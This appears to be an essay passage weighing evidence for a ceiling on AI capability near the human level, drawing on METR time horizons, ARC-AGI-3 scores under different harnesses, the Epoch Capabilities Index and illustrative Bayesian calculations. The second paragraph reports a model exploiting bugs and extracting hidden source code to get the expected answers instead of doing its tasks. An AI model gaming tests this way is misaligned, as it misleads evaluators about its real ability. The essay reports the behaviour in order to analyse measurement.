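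METR has since added longer tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which gives the main figures second-hand, the best models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, slightly faster than on the original chart.

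Cheating makes measurements of a model's ability less reliable. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes exploited bugs instead of doing the task. In one case it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these attempts. A model that cheats undetected can appear to keep improving after its real ability has levelled off.

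### Methods that stall

A model can also get stuck because of the way people use it. ARC-AGI-3, from the non-profit ARC Prize, is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People solved all 135 games, but when the test came out in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.50%, by ARC Prize's revised figures.

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that ARC Prize scores each level by dividing a person's number of actions by the machine's and squaring the result. The person is the second-best of ten first-time players. A machine that needs twice as many actions as the person gets only 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Squaring also makes late progress look dramatic, because a machine that goes from needing twice as many actions to needing 25% more rises from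 25% to 64%. The score for a level is capped at 100%, so it can't show how far a machine is ahead of people.

On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 under comparable conditions, less than six months after the test came out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports how the score changed with more reasoning effort. ARC Prize ran the model with two harnesses, the programs that connect a model to a game and manage its memory. The standard harness carried forward only the notes the model saved. The other also kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long histories.

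| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that retains reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard harness, each increase in effort added less to the score than the one before: 16.2 points, then 4.5, then 3.4. Someone with only those results might have guessed that the model had a ceiling at about 65%. With the other harness, the same model solved almost everything, and its scores are also flat only because they are already close to the maximum.

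GPT-5.6 Sol's first scores were even more misleading. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives its overall scores as 7.8% in the official test and 38.3% with OpenAI's settings. That is almost a fivefold gain, but OpenAI reports a tripling, so the two comparisons may not cover the same games. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted general settings of this kind as long as companies clearly report them and the cost, but he ruled out harnesses built for the test.

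A harness built for a particular game can make a model look far better than it is. With one such harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game its designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Training may have a similar effect. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 nearly quadrupled the record on ARC-AGI-3 in July but improved much less on a private set of puzzle games called Witness. When a Witness game combined rules in an unfamiliar way, Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor. Anthropic may have trained it on puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-3, though nobody outside the company knows.

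To find out whether a plateau is a real limit, researchers can change the test and then the method. If a harder or corrected test separates the systems again, the old test could no longer measure their differences. If a new harness, training method or type of program gets further, the plateau came from the old method. A real limit would remain after both changes. Checkers has such a limit, but researchers know this from a proof, not from watching programs level off.

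### Trends across many tests

Combining many tests reduces the problem of saturation, because some tests are still hard after machines reach top scores on others. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* is the most useful combined measure for detecting a plateau.

| Model | Date | Score | Points per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | About 9 |
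| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | About 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | About 16 |

If machines had a ceiling just above the best current models, the last column would fall. So far it has risen, though four models are a rough sample and scores differ slightly between editions of the index. Smaller updates point the same way. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that in November GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Those figures come from OpenAI.

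The strongest contrary evidence comes from inside the AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. He estimates that OpenAI's models have an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes on the company's own research tasks, meaning they succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person that long. He had already raised this figure to allow for impossible tasks and faulty tools. The figure for Google is about nine minutes. By contrast, METR's tests gave Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of four hours, and projections from the Capabilities Index put today's best models at 33 times Naam's figure for OpenAI.

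Part of the gap arises because METR times its tasks using a generally skilled programmer, who may take up to ten times as long as a specialist. The rest is probably because real work comes with vague instructions and no ready-made automatic check. But the gap doesn't establish a ceiling. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at one doubling every four months, real work would lag the benchmarks by about 20 months.

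A stall in AI's progress on real work would be more worrying for those who expect no ceiling. In September Naam read OpenAI's first figures, from early 2026, as flat. OpenAI's November update covers a longer period and appears to show progress. Between March and the autumn, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. They now succeed more often on the longer tasks than they did on the shorter ones in March. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give the agents.

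Naam still finds that the 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts implied. Both findings can be true if agents have become better at long tasks they used to fail but still make too many mistakes on short ones. Four months is also a short time to detect a trend.

Steady progress can hide diminishing returns too, if companies keep paying more for each gain. METR estimates that Anthropic's internal capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, and attributes most of the acceleration to AI-assisted research. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Companies would have to publish their inputs alongside their results to settle the matter.

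### What each side should expect to see

People who expect a ceiling near the human level and people who don't should make different predictions about the next few years.

| What to watch | With a ceiling near the human level | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Different methods | They stall at the same level, even on new tests | Some method gets past any level where others stall |
| More computing power | It stops helping in every domain | It keeps helping, though perhaps at rising cost |
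| People working with machines | They keep improving the machines' results | They eventually have nothing to add |

Different companies' models do cluster. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) rates models on a test of office work. Gemini 4 Carbon, Grok 4.7, Muse Wonder and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which come from four developers, are within 69 Elo points of each other, so the best would beat the worst about 60% of the time. But Gemini 4 Carbon scored 126 points higher than Gemini 4 Argon, which Google had announced only a month earlier, so the cluster is still moving upward. These models also all rely on large neural networks, so if they stalled together, the shared method could be the cause. A better test would need systems that learn in a very different way.

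More computing power still helps in the domains where researchers can measure its effect best, such as mathematics, programming and games. Higher reasoning effort can also cost less. With the standard harness on ARC-AGI-3, Astra cost $48,090 to run at medium effort and $26,098 at maximum effort, because it needed far fewer moves even though it used more reasoning on each one. It is much harder to tell whether more computing power helps with negotiation or forming new concepts, because neither has an agreed score.

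People already have practically nothing to add to a chess program's moves, but they still add a lot to AI research. OpenAI's researchers attribute most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra to people, although one said that an agent had suggested important ideas. The researchers also think they are better than the models at choosing what to investigate, though one was not at all sure this would last. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team for three months to keep the best coding agents.

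Genewein and colleagues mention a definition of ASI under which a machine would qualify if it did practically as well alone as with a large group of people. They prefer their other definition, partly because people would still have to decide which results were worth having. Comparing the machine's performance with and without people would still be a useful way to measure the human contribution, if researchers repeated the comparison as machines improved. People who expect a ceiling and people who don't would both expect a human contribution in 2026. If it stayed the same size for decades, through several changes of method, that would suggest a ceiling for machines only. This comparison alone can't rule out a ceiling shared by people and machines, because people might then have nothing to add.

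### An illustrative calculation

Bayes' rule shows how much such observations should change someone's mind. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to a ceiling near the human level. They then see rapid progress across a wide range of tasks, which they think had a 10% chance of happening if the ceiling exists and a 60% chance if it doesn't.

Of 1,000 hypothetical worlds that fit this person's starting opinion, 200 have a ceiling, and rapid progress occurs in 20 of those. The other 800 have no such ceiling, and rapid progress occurs in 480 of them. Only 20 of the 500 worlds with rapid progress have a ceiling, so seeing rapid progress lowers the probability of a ceiling from 20% to 4%.

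The answer changes if the evidence covers only tasks with checkable answers. Ord points out that much recent progress came from training on tasks whose answers a program can check, and that performance may level off where no such check exists. A ceiling might therefore affect only tasks without checkable answers, such as choosing a research question or judging a rival's intentions. Suppose the person splits the 20% equally between a ceiling on all tasks and a ceiling on only these tasks.

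| Possibility | Worlds | Chance of progress on checkable tasks | Worlds with that progress | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on all tasks | 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 2% |
| Ceiling only on tasks without checkable answers | 100 | 0.6 | 60 | 11% |
| No ceiling near the human level | 800 | 0.6 | 480 | 87% |

The combined chance of a ceiling is now 13% instead of 4%. The evidence counts strongly against a ceiling on all tasks but makes the narrower one slightly more likely.

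The real evidence is closer to the second calculation. FrontierMath, ARC-AGI-3 and METR's original tasks all have results that a computer can check. Faisal reports that on work requiring judgement, no model in METR's November update reached the standard. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes a similar caution from ARC Prize that its closed and predictable games don't reproduce the complexity of the real world. Other things matter besides whether results can be checked. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models, even though engineers can test such code.

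Counting the same evidence twice would also be a mistake. If a second result were equally strong and independent of the first, it would lower the 4% to about 0.7%. But the Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon aren't fully independent, because they measure many of the same models on similar work.

This evidence also doesn't count against a much higher ceiling. If the ceiling were a thousand times human ability, progress in 2026 would look the same as it would with no ceiling. Someone who thought a high ceiling was half as likely as no ceiling should still think so after seeing the evidence.

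### Why failures can't prove the claim

A record of failures covers only the machines that people have built so far, so it can't prove that machines will never reach the top tier, though it can make that claim more likely. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the top tier is out of reach and that, if it isn't, machines have a 10% chance of reaching it each year. After ten years without success, the 20% should rise to about 42%, and after 50 years to about 98%, but it never reaches 100%. If the yearly chance were only 1%, ten years of failure would raise the 20% to less than 22%.

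Only an argument from mathematics or physics, like Turing's proof about the halting problem, could show that no future machine can reach the top tier. However, no number of failures could refute the claim that machines will eventually reach it. Both sides would learn more from predictions with dates, such as a prediction that a machine will pass a stated test by 2035.

One clear instance would refute the claim that machines never reach transcendental intelligence. The machine would have to keep out-thinking capable people in many domains, even after they had looked for its weaknesses. If it won every ordinary contest, judges could give it a handicap, as in odds games. It would also have to make rapid conceptual leaps. A model trained only on old text might reach a known concept by itself, but people could take years to confirm the value of a concept new to everyone, so the claim could be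 false for some time before anyone knew.
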